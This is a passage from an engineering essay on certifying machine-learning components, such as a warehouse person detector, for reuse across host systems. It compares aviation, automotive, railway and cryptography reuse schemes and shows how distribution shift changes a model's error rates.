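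This handles the failures a detector can report. A missed person doesn't fit any of these levels, because the detector's output is then an ordinary "no person". The truck maker can make the fourth premise true by treating that output as fallible and adding a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner, that can stop the truck by itself. But a truck that already has such a scanner may not need a certified camera for safety.

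Even where Rushby's method works, each program is certified for its job in one particular aircraft, and the method shows only that the programs can run together there. No program gets a certificate that is good for all aircraft, so the method offers less than a detector company would like.

The fifth premise is easier to satisfy because the identification numbers and electronic signatures that radio makers use would also work for a detector, at least until someone updates the model.

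### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists have a method for dividing a safety argument between a part and its surroundings. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces it to Amir Pnueli. For each component, engineers state what they assume about its environment and what behaviour they guarantee as long as those assumptions are true. They can then check the components one at a time.

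The simplest rule, in the notation of Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, is:

⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together give ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

Let M₁ be the truck, M₂ the detector and P the property that the truck stops before it touches anyone. A is the assumption that the detector reports every person 5 metres away within 0.3 seconds. The first term means that the truck satisfies P in any system where A is true. The second means that the detector satisfies A with no assumptions. If both are true, the truck and detector together satisfy P.

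In practice the detector would need an assumption of its own. Its pictures may blur at high speed, so perhaps it detects people reliably only if the truck stays below 4 m/s. The truck, in turn, slows down near people only if the detector reports them. Since each guarantee depends on the other, the two together don't show that the detector works or that the truck slows down. Both guarantees would still hold if the truck drove towards somebody at 6 m/s with a blurred camera, because neither one's condition would be met.

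The solution is to bring time into the argument. Suppose each component behaves properly at any given moment if the other has behaved properly at every earlier moment. If both behave properly at the start, neither can be the first to fail, so neither ever fails. Rushby presents a rule of this kind by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan and uses proof-checking software to confirm that it is sound for two components. But a trained detector behaves properly at the next moment only with some probability, and over a long shift the small chances of a miss add up.

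### What a host needs from its neural network

Păsăreanu and colleagues departed from the usual approach by leaving the network out of the analysis and calculating what the rest of the system needed from it. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A controller uses both estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction.

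The team modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement, let the network give any answer, and computed which sequences of answers kept the aircraft safe. The result is the *weakest assumption*, which forbids only the unsafe sequences. In the coarsest version, with three bands for position and three for heading, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had only 7.

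Some of the detector's wrong answers turned out to be harmless. When the aircraft is in the outer band on one side and its nose points well outwards, three of the nine possible answers are acceptable, including two wrong ones, because all three make the controller steer back towards the centre. But which mistakes are harmless depends on the controller and the aircraft, so the same mistake could take the aircraft off the taxiway with a different controller.

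The argument also required a proof that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, which Păsăreanu and colleagues considered infeasible because the network is large and the camera and its surroundings are hard to model. They proposed using the assumption as a runtime monitor that aborts the run when the sequence of network outputs violates it. A calculation based on 11,108 images found that the chance of an abort approaches certainty as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. A warehouse truck could probably tolerate occasional stops, but if they happen too often, somebody may switch the monitor off.

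An integrator may not need to model the network at all. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that a bound on the perception error is enough for reasoning about safety. A *perception contract* builds on this by giving, for each true situation, a set of readings that the perception system may produce. The contract requires *conformance*, meaning that the real readings always fall in the set, and *correctness*, meaning that the controller keeps the system safe whichever reading in the set it receives. A certificate would need a similar division of labour, with the module maker showing conformance and the integrator showing correctness.

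In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tried the idea on a simulated car that follows a lane behind another car. They combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. When the controllers received the true positions, every scenario ended safely. When two standard vision networks supplied the positions, the 9 clear-weather scenarios ended safely, but all 45 in bad weather ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. The team then added a correction that finds the situations that could have produced each reading and makes the controller act on the riskiest. Situations on the road can be ranked roughly by how close the car is to danger, whereas images have no natural order from easy to hard. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and slowed the corrected runs by 2.8 percent on average.

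Three controllers each faced 15 bad-weather scenarios with the same networks and the same correction, but the 12 remaining failures were split 9, 3 and 0 among them. Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 to conformance, since the true situation sometimes lay outside the calculated set. On separate test data, it lay inside the set 91.2 percent of the time. Different steering probably takes the car to different positions, which lead to different perception errors. The simulation is small, but it is the clearest example here of a component whose safety record depends on its host.

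Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that a contract that isn't met gives no measure of how unsafe the system is. They calculated probabilities instead, again for TaxiNet, and treated bright and dark images separately. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images and 53.87 percent of dark ones. For an aircraft that most likely starts straight and centred, the worst-case chance of straying too far over 40 time steps was 3.0 percent in bright light and 55.1 percent in the dark. Pooling the images gave 30.7 percent, which overstates the risk in bright light and understates it in the dark. A certificate with a single average accuracy would mislead integrators in the same way.

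Their method also lets engineers reuse results. If the chance of an error is at most ε on each stretch of a journey, and each stretch ends in the conditions that the next one assumes, then the chance of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 1 percent, the chance over ten stretches is at most 9.6 percent. But the layout of the route can matter a lot. For a simulated model racing car, Watson and colleagues found a worst-case error of 6.9 percent over four right turns and 33.8 percent over four left turns.

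All of these guarantees depend on data from particular surroundings, so an integrator needs a way to tell whether they still apply. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a second number to the guarantee, the confidence that the original model still describes the system in a new place. They tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. In four trials under the original conditions, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten trials with a strong bias in the estimates, it was 0.0000, and the agent's success rate fell from 100 percent to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent.

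That separation would be a bit less clean in practice, because Peper and colleagues left out the smaller shifts, which they could not classify conclusively. The check also used 1,000 recorded runs in each new environment, with the true state known throughout. A truck maker that had to collect similar data in every customer's warehouse would lose much of what it hoped to save by buying a certified part.

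### Whether a part can be safe at all

One objection to certifying components separately is that safety is a property of whole systems, so a "safe detector" makes no more sense than a safe brick. Aviation regulators act much as if they agreed. The FAA has some weak mechanisms for reusable components, but the first certification always covers a whole system, and the agency reserves the right to look inside the parts. Rushby knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed building a system's assurance from that of its components.

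I think the objection rules out certifying a part as "safe", but not certifying it at all. The FCC certifies that a Wi-Fi module's emissions stay within certain limits under certain conditions, not that the module is safe in every product. A body could similarly certify that a detector responds within 0.3 seconds at 5 metres, with a stated miss rate in stated lighting. The truck maker would remain responsible for the claim that the truck will not run anyone over. *Assurance cases*, documented arguments that connect a safety claim to its evidence, can divide responsibility in the same way. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes a modular version in which a manufacturer builds its case on those of its suppliers.

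However, this reply leaves the integrator with far more to do. Dealing with the remaining host effects of a radio mostly takes check measurements and some attention to antennas and distances. For a detector, the integrator has to consider the speed, the brakes, the mounting, the site and the response to a missed person, which make up most of the safety argument. The truck maker still avoids having to test the model itself, which is useful because few truck makers could collect and label enough images of people in warehouses.

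There may also be hazards that neither company thought to list. Rushby calls this the problem of "unbounded relevance", a phrase from the software engineer Anthony Hall, and notes that methods such as hazard analysis and fault trees can help limit the search. For example, drivers who learn that the truck usually stops by itself may look over their shoulders less often. No test of the camera would show that, and a test of the truck might not either unless it ran for months with real drivers.

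## Reusable certified software in aircraft, cars, railways and cryptography

The schemes that let suppliers of conventional software reuse their approval evidence are closer precedents for a person detector than radio-module approval is. A radio module has a metal can around it and a physical output that a laboratory can measure, and software has neither. Aircraft, car and railway engineers each have such a reuse scheme for safety, and the US government has one for encryption. In all four, the supplier may finish the part before it knows which products the part will go into. It has to make assumptions about what those products will need from the part and provide to it, and give each integrator those assumptions in writing.

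### Credit for part of the work in aircraft

Developers of airborne software generally follow the DO-178 standard, which sets objectives such as testing every requirement. The objectives become stricter as the software's level rises from E (a failure has no effect on safety) to A (a failure could be catastrophic). Before 2004, a company that sold an operating system to several avionics makers had no procedure for carrying accepted evidence from one maker's project to another's. It either resubmitted everything or traced the evidence back through the earlier approval and argued that it still applied. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), advisory circular AC 20-148, created such a procedure.

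The FAA accepts a piece of software together with the records of its development and testing. For each DO-178 objective, the developer claims full, partial or no credit, and states its assumptions and the work that remains for the integrator. In claiming credit for a set of tests, for example, the developer may assume that the integrator will use the same source code, compiler and settings, because a different compiler can turn the same source into a different program. An integrator that switches compilers loses credit for the objective those tests support but may keep it for others.

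If any work remains on an objective, the developer can claim only partial credit, even if it has specified exactly what the integrator must do. The FAA considered it unlikely that a component would satisfy every objective. A developer usually can't test its software on the integrator's hardware, or measure whether it will get enough memory and processor time there. It also can't trace its requirements to those of an aircraft it has never seen. The integrator must do all of this, and must also study the developer's list of unsolved problems and the component's record in service.

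The FAA writes an acceptance letter for a reusable software component only after approving an actual product or piece of equipment that contains it. The first customer will probably spend more than it would on an ordinary approval, so all the companies involved must agree at the start that the component is meant for reuse. Later projects can use the unchanged component within the letter's limits without another FAA review of its data, as long as the new installation raises no concerns. However, the FAA must emphasise in the letter that acceptance in one project does not mean approval in another.

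The letter does not cover a changed version. The developer must analyse what the change affects and have the new version accepted as part of a project. The circular's examples of harmful changes include those that leave less than 5 percent of the memory or less than 10 percent of the processing time to spare. Even an unchanged component may stop counting as reusable if the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition, for any system that contains it. Developers therefore have to keep a list of everyone who uses their component and set up a way to share problem reports with them.

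The FAA still lists AC 20-148 as active, although it cites DO-178B, which DO-178C has since replaced. The FAA's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* page lists AC 20-148 next to a newer circular, AC 20-115D, on the use of DO-178 itself.

### Assumed requirements in cars

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a *safety element out of context*, such as a microcontroller or communication software, without knowing which car will use it. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, explains how this works for software. The supplier guesses what cars will need from the element (the *assumed safety requirements*), states what the element needs from the car (the *assumptions of use*), and records both in a safety manual. The supplier, not a regulator, then produces the argument and evidence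 that the element meets the assumed requirements whenever the car meets the assumptions.

ISO 26262 does not cover warehouse trucks, but the truck maker could use the same method. If the detector's manual listed detection at 5 metres within 0.3 seconds as an assumed requirement, the truck maker would know before buying it that it doesn't fit a truck that needs 5.2 metres to stop. ZVEI says integrators can then either treat the element as unsuitable or add safety measures, which here could be a lower speed limit.

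Assumptions of use matter most for inputs. Elsewhere in the guideline, ZVEI analyses software for a steering lock, which must engage only when the car is standing still. If the speed signal wrongly reads zero, the software will lock the steering of a moving car even if it works perfectly. The remedy is to check the signal for corruption and to require the rest of the car to supply the speed at ASIL D, the standard's strictest safety level. A company selling only the lock software could not meet the second requirement itself, so it would have to state the requirement as an assumption in its manual and rely on the car maker to read it.

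The supplier's evidence remains valid only while the target vehicle matches the assumed one. Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Management Guideline*, which governs a shared software platform for cars, also requires someone to validate the assumptions when the element goes into its target application. The current published edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. A draft of the next Part 10, which explains these elements, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026 (ISO, 2026), so voting runs into January 2027.

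### Generic safety cases on the railways

Railway signalling suppliers use *safety cases*, documents that set out the evidence that a system is safe. The European standard for signalling electronics, EN 50129, distinguishes a generic product, a generic application (a class of uses for such products) and a specific application, such as one station. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) explains that railways are meant to accept each other's approvals of generic products and generic applications, but not of specific applications.

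The supplier of a generic product must make assumptions about the product's surroundings, its interfaces and the hazards there. Under the 2018 edition of the standard, as published by the Dutch standards body NEN (2018), these assumptions become *safety-related application conditions*, which the integrator must observe. A supplier can omit a condition by showing that the user's own procedures already cover it.

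In *Safety Assessment Report for the STM-DK Generic Application version 03.00.13*, Lyngby and Johansen (2021) assessed signalling equipment for the Danish rail infrastructure company. They saw no reason not to approve version 03.00.13 for use in specific applications, provided each application fulfils the rules and conditions in the safety case. Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, encourages applicants to consider generic safety cases as building blocks that reduce later assessment, but only a project-specific safety case can support an authorisation.

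Reuse has practical limits even among countries that share the standard. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022) describes difficulties in getting EU countries to recognise each other's results on whether a change fits safely into the railway. It also requires a risk assessment for every new or modified element, however minor the change. A generic safety case can supply evidence for that assessment but cannot replace it.

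The current edition of EN 50129 dates from May 2026, and national bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw standards that conflict with it. BSI notes that in a partly modified system, the new parts may comply with one edition and the old parts with another. In that case, nobody can declare that the whole system complies with either.

### Cryptographic modules and the computers they run on

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) validates modules against it. For a software module, the certificate lists *operational environments*, typically an operating system on a particular processor. A company can build the module into its own product without having the encryption validated again, but it has to check that the product runs in a listed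 environment. Buyers also check this, according to *wolfCrypt FIPS 140-3 Available Now* by wolfSSL, which sells validated modules and so has an interest in saying so.

The environment can be quite specific. Many processors have built-in circuits that speed up encryption. In August 2026, NIST made explicit that new applications must use known circuits, which its guidance identifies by processor family and microarchitecture.

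Not every scheme treats changes as the FAA's does. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) lists separate routes for changes that don't affect security, newly found vulnerabilities, updated algorithms and new environments. A new environment can be "vendor affirmed", which means that it rests on the vendor's word. Having separate routes would be attractive for AI components, whose makers may want to change anything from a label on the housing to the whole model.

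Validation also expires. In 2022, NIST announced that it would keep newly validated FIPS 140-3 modules on its active list for five years. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* warned organisations still relying on modules validated under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, of a September 2026 deadline. A module can therefore lose its standing because the requirements have changed, even if its code stays the same.

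Encryption software is easy to move between computers because a cipher has one correct output for a given input and key, so a laboratory can test it on any machine by comparing its outputs with known correct ones. The laboratory has no such list of correct outputs for the images a detector will process in a warehouse.

### The missing limit in Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The software that failed came from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the inquiry chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the explosion to a single conversion between two number formats.

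The rocket measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a box containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. It carried two identical boxes, one active and one in reserve. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch and produced meaningless results after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had let this part run for 50 seconds after the box entered flight mode, so that they could resume the countdown after a late hold without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

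The alignment software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed within this limit for as long as the alignment software ran. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value exceeded the limit.

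The conversion caused an error, and the computer in the reserve box shut down, as its specification required after any error of this kind. The active box did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It then transmitted diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, aerodynamic forces tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired.

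The engineers had considered this type of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and partly because they believed those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements for the box.

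The interface omitted the assumption that the horizontal bias would stay at or below 32,767 while the alignment software was running. If the supplier had stated it, the rocket's designers could have compared it with the planned flight. Lions concluded that declaring such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

Testing did not fill the gap. The supplier had tested the box under harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 was expected to produce, but never with the Ariane 5 trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight included the trajectory but used a software model in place of the real box, partly because the engineers considered the box fully qualified on its own. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. A truck maker could make the same mistake by treating a detector's certificate as a reason to leave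 the detector out of its tests of the whole truck.

The reserve box did not help because it ran the same software on the same data. NEN's text of the railway standard lets designers count two functions as fully independent protection only if they use different approaches or technology, and it counts two identical units as protection only against random faults. Two copies of the same person detector, given the same scene, would similarly tend to miss the same person.

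Reuse normally leaves unneeded functions like the alignment software, because a part built for many products does more than any one of them requires. Lions recommended that no software function should run in flight unless the flight needs it. But ZVEI points out that deleting the surplus code creates a special version for one customer, which no longer benefits from the experience of all the others. ISO 26262 allows the integrator to deactivate the unneeded functions instead, if it can make sure they stay off.

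The missing limit could have been recorded under AC 20-148, in the car supplier's safety manual or in the railway application conditions. But a developer can only record a limit it knows about, and limits are much harder to find when nobody wrote the rules that the software follows.

### From written code to trained models

An engineer could have found the Ariane 5 limit by reading the code. Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check them. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain that this tracing fails for a neural network because it may have millions of parameters, and nobody can point to the ones that implement "detect the runway".

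Durand and colleagues would treat the model as a black box and test it on a *certification set*, which is a set of images that a separate team keeps hidden from the developers. The model has to reach a required failure rate on this set. In their illustrative analysis of a landing system, failing to detect the runway is a Level C failure with a permitted probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. Even if the model never fails in testing, showing with 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit takes about 30,000 independent approaches, since (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is about 30,000.

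The test approaches must also represent the conditions of use in the right proportions, because the overall failure rate is an average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here pᵢ is the failure rate in condition i, such as fog, and wᵢ is the share of approaches in that condition. If a developer certifies only P, the certificate assumes one operator's mix of weather. If the developer states each pᵢ, other integrators can insert their own shares, provided the conditions capture everything that affects the failure rate. But the developer then needs enough test data for every condition, which may multiply the 30,000.

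In cars, ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctions and, as ISO states, not the nominal performance of a system. A detector that misses someone in dim light may have no broken part and no programming error, so the standard may not cover the miss. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, directly addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles. In *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), a Chinese-language preview, UL Solutions reported that the third edition of ISO 26262, which it expected in 2027, would adapt the standard's software part to machine learning, add guidance on training data and align with ISO/PAS 8800.

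The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have a joint project, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, on aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The ISO/IEC 22440 series covers functional safety and AI in general, so it is probably more relevant to a warehouse truck than the car and aircraft documents are.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with guidance on AI that assists a human crew. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Its approach builds on a study with the company Daedalean, which Durand and colleagues summarise. Developers first train and verify the model, then verify it again in the form that will run in the aircraft. A company selling a detector for several processors might train and verify the model once, but would have to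 repeat the second verification for each processor.

These efforts have made more progress on what kinds of evidence to collect than on how much. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) compiled a long list for NASA in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems*. It includes evidence that the data are representative, complete and accurate, that the model handles inputs it has not seen, and that it still performs after conversion into an executable program. The list covers only models that stay fixed in service. Agogino and colleagues left open how much evidence would be enough for a given level of criticality. An authority would need to decide that before it could grant a detector anything like full credit.

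### A vehicle detector on a reconnaissance aircraft

In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried out a certification process on Air Sight, which classifies military and civilian vehicles in images from a reconnaissance aircraft. Air Sight uses YOLOv8, a widely used object detection model. The trial was a research exercise, not an approval by an aviation authority.

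The team placed Air Sight at Level D, where a software failure has only minor consequences for the aircraft. This is about the easiest case that still requires certification, but the level reflects only danger to the aircraft. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system's output may influence tactical decisions, and mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one could have grave consequences for the people in it.

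They kept the ordinary DO-178C process for the conventional software and added checks on the data, the model and its use by human operators. The model met its overall accuracy requirements, although it performed unevenly across types of vehicle. Other evidence was missing or unfavourable even at this low level:

- Some of the image records did not state the lighting or weather, so the team could not fully show that the data covered the intended conditions.
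- Accuracy fell when the images were noisy or the surroundings changed.
- Operators had difficulty interpreting the system's decisions in complex, fast-changing scenes.
- The team had no structured procedure for approving updates after certification.

The process produces one score from 0 to 100, a weighted sum of the scores for development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management. A score of at least 80 but below 90 earns the label "Strong Assurance", the second highest of five. If the four weights were equal, a system that scored 100 in three areas and 20 in verification would get 80 and earn that label. The FAA's older method, which gives credit for each objective separately, is less convenient for an integrator but safer, because under it good record-keeping can't compensate for missing tests.

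The lack of an update procedure was a serious problem because monitoring showed that Air Sight was encountering vehicles and conditions that its training data did not represent. The natural remedy is to retrain the model, but under AC 20-148 a retrained model would be a changed component, which the old acceptance letter would not cover.

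## When the host supplies different inputs

The unfamiliar vehicles in Air Sight's images are an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs used to test a model and those it receives in use. Nobody can shield a person detector from such differences, since it has to respond to whatever the camera captures. Its error rate therefore depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the detector itself.

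### The same detector in two warehouses

*Theory of Software Reliability Based on Components* (Hamlet, Mason and Woit, 2001) describes the resulting dilemma for conventional software. Developers can't certify a component for every use because they can't know how buyers will use it, but if every buyer has to certify it again, buying it loses much of its appeal. An earlier version, *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, contrasts software with mechanical parts. Engineers can state how reliable a mechanical part is for any use within a tolerance range, but software fails on particular inputs, which one host may send constantly and another almost never.

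Their solution was a data sheet. The developer divides the possible inputs into classes and measures the failure rate in each, and the buyer supplies the share of each class in its own product. The overall failure rate is then the same weighted average that Durand and colleagues used for their landing system, with hᵢ for the share of class i and fᵢ for the failure rate in it:

F = h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + … + hₙfₙ

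Take a detector that misses 0.1 percent of people in good light and 2 percent in dim light, and compare the laboratory's test with a warehouse that works mostly at night:

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of test | Adds to test result | Share in night warehouse | Adds to warehouse result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Dim light | 2% | 10% | 0.20% | 80% | 1.60% |
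| Overall | | | 0.29% | | 1.62% |

The detector misses people more than five times as often in the warehouse, with no change to the model. The shares have to be calculated from encounters with people, which may not follow hours of operation. For example, a building that is dim for 80 percent of the day may have most of its encounters near a well-lit loading door.

Suppose there is also a cold store whose door lets out fog, and 5 percent of encounters happen in that fog, which the laboratory never tested. The other 95 percent contribute 0.95 × 1.62, or about 1.54 percentage points, to the overall miss rate. The fog adds anywhere from 0 points, if the detector misses no one in it, to 5 points, if it misses everyone, so the overall rate could be between 1.54 and 6.54 percent. The certificate doesn't narrow that range because it gives no bound on the miss rate in fog.

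### What a test without misses proves

If a laboratory tests a better detector on 3,000 people and it misses none, the same calculation as for the landing system gives 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1 percent. With no misses, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

This bound applies only to the mix in the test. With the 90/10 mix, 300 of the 3,000 people stood in dim light, so the clean result can't rule out a miss rate of 1 percent there. In the night warehouse, that rate would produce an overall miss rate of 0.8 percent, eight times the laboratory's bound.

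The tests must also be independent, and ten photographs of one person in one aisle are not ten independent tests. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, show how much this can matter. They had three AI models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times per chemical. The best model made no mistakes in 90 runs. The upper end of its estimated failure rate was 3.6 percent when they treated every run as independent, but 33.5 percent when they counted each chemical once. A detector's certificate should therefore state the number of test images and how many different people, sites and days they came from.

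### Other people and other places

Hospitals have already tried one model in many hosts. In 2018, Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version had fixed coefficients, which makes it comparable to a frozen detector.

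Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites that Epic had not chosen and found an AUROC of 0.65. Nine of those sites were hospitals in a single study, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

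Some of the gap between 0.65 and Epic's figures may come from different definitions of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one definition to 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, and the first version's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The definition depends partly on when doctors order antibiotics and cultures, so differences in medical practice could explain some of the spread. Even so, an integrator who had seen only the best site's result would have greatly overestimated the model's performance at the worst.

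The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, after each health system fine-tuned it on its own past patients. Even then, the score threshold for catching 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold.

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 71.5 percent of Emory's cases and 38.9 percent of Michigan's. If that explains most of the difference in results, the sites differed mainly in their mix of patients, and the weighted average could predict the result at a fifth site. Calculating that average would require separate results for emergency, ward and intensive-care patients, which the study did not report.

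Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a closer match to the warehouse detector. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a dark test track, varying its clothing and the street lighting. Reflective strips on the joints and limbs help human drivers recognise a person at night, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda braked at any level of lighting when the mannequin wore black clothing with these strips. Both cars had slowed for the mannequin in plain black clothing, and the Mazda had cut its speed by 84 percent under the brightest lights. The Subaru avoided the mannequin in all but one of its 53 trials.

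The experiment was small, with at most three trials per combination, and it tested whole cars rather than detectors alone. However, the American motoring organisation AAA found something similar in 2024 and 2025 cars. In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. By day, the clothing did no harm, and an AAA fact sheet (2025) gives a collision-avoidance rate of 95 percent.

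High-visibility clothing and darkness therefore interact. A laboratory that tested high-visibility clothing only by day and ordinary clothes at night could miss the problem. Warehouse workers often wear reflective clothing, so a truck maker would especially want results for reflective clothing in the dark.

### Another sensor or mounting

A host can also change the input a model receives from the same scene. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI system for breast screening on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme. The system carried the CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. The mammograms came from three types of X-ray machine, and the team used the same AI version and threshold for all of them. The AI flagged 90.5 percent of the cancers on Siemens and GE images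 but only 65.7 percent on Philips images.

The Philips result is uncertain because it is based on only 35 cancers. The AI caught 23 of them, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48 to 81 percent. Harder images probably don't explain the misses, since radiologists had caught 94.3 percent of the cancers on that machine. The training data is a more likely explanation, because an executive of the AI's maker said it came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The AI also gave Philips images much lower scores, with a median of 3 out of 100 compared with 10 for Siemens.

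Lowering the threshold for Philips images raised the share of cancers flagged to 77.1 percent. Blum and colleagues chose the new threshold and measured the improvement on the same images, so even that figure may be too high. They suggest that some machines may need their own thresholds and that clinics may have to stop using the AI on others.

Replacing a machine with a newer one from the same maker can change an AI's results. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women from five British screening services. It would have recalled 10.9 percent of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine for further checks, and 6.3 percent of those imaged on an older one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a British programme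 where an AI recalled 48.3 percent of women at the supplier's threshold. The review reports that local adjustment brought this down to 13.0 percent, but a software upgrade by the maker of the X-ray equipment then roughly tripled the rate, although the AI itself had not changed.

Selling the detector in a sealed camera would prevent many of these problems, because every host would have the same lens, image sensor and image processing. But the mounting would still differ. A camera on top of a truck points down at heads and shoulders, while one on a floor-cleaning robot may capture mostly legs. The effect of the host could well be larger in a warehouse than in mammography, because radiographers position every patient in a similar way and no one positions the people who walk in front of a truck.

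### The same miss with other consequences

Even if two hosts supply identical inputs, the same miss rate can mean different levels of danger. Let N be the number of encounters in which the machine ought to stop, and sᵢ the chance that a miss in condition i injures somebody. The expected number of injuries is

N × (h₁f₁s₁ + h₂f₂s₂ + … + hₙfₙsₙ)

The detector's maker can measure only the fᵢ. In an invented example, the detector has a miss rate of 0.29 percent in both a warehouse truck and a fenced robot cell. The truck has 200 relevant encounters per shift, so the detector misses someone about every second shift. But the driver is also watching, so perhaps only one miss in 10,000 injures anybody, which at five shifts a week is one injury in about 66 years. A worker enters the robot cell once a week, so the detector misses someone about once in seven years. The cell has no driver to notice the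 worker, and if half of the misses cause an injury, somebody is injured about once in 13 years. That is five times as often as with the truck, even though the detector misses far fewer people in the cell.

The National Academies recommend demanding much lower error rates in scenarios where errors do more harm, and point to training methods that give more harmful errors more weight. A company selling to many hosts doesn't know how much harm an error would do in each one. A crouching person may be rare around trucks, but in a robot cell, a crouching person may be the technician repairing the robot.

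False alarms also do more harm in some hosts than in others. A needless stop slows a floor-cleaning robot, but hard braking could make a truck drop its load. When the second Epic model was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 26 percent of the patients it flagged in Oregon had sepsis, compared with 13 percent in Michigan. Staff in Michigan therefore had to check about twice as many flagged patients for each real case.

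### Declaring an operating envelope

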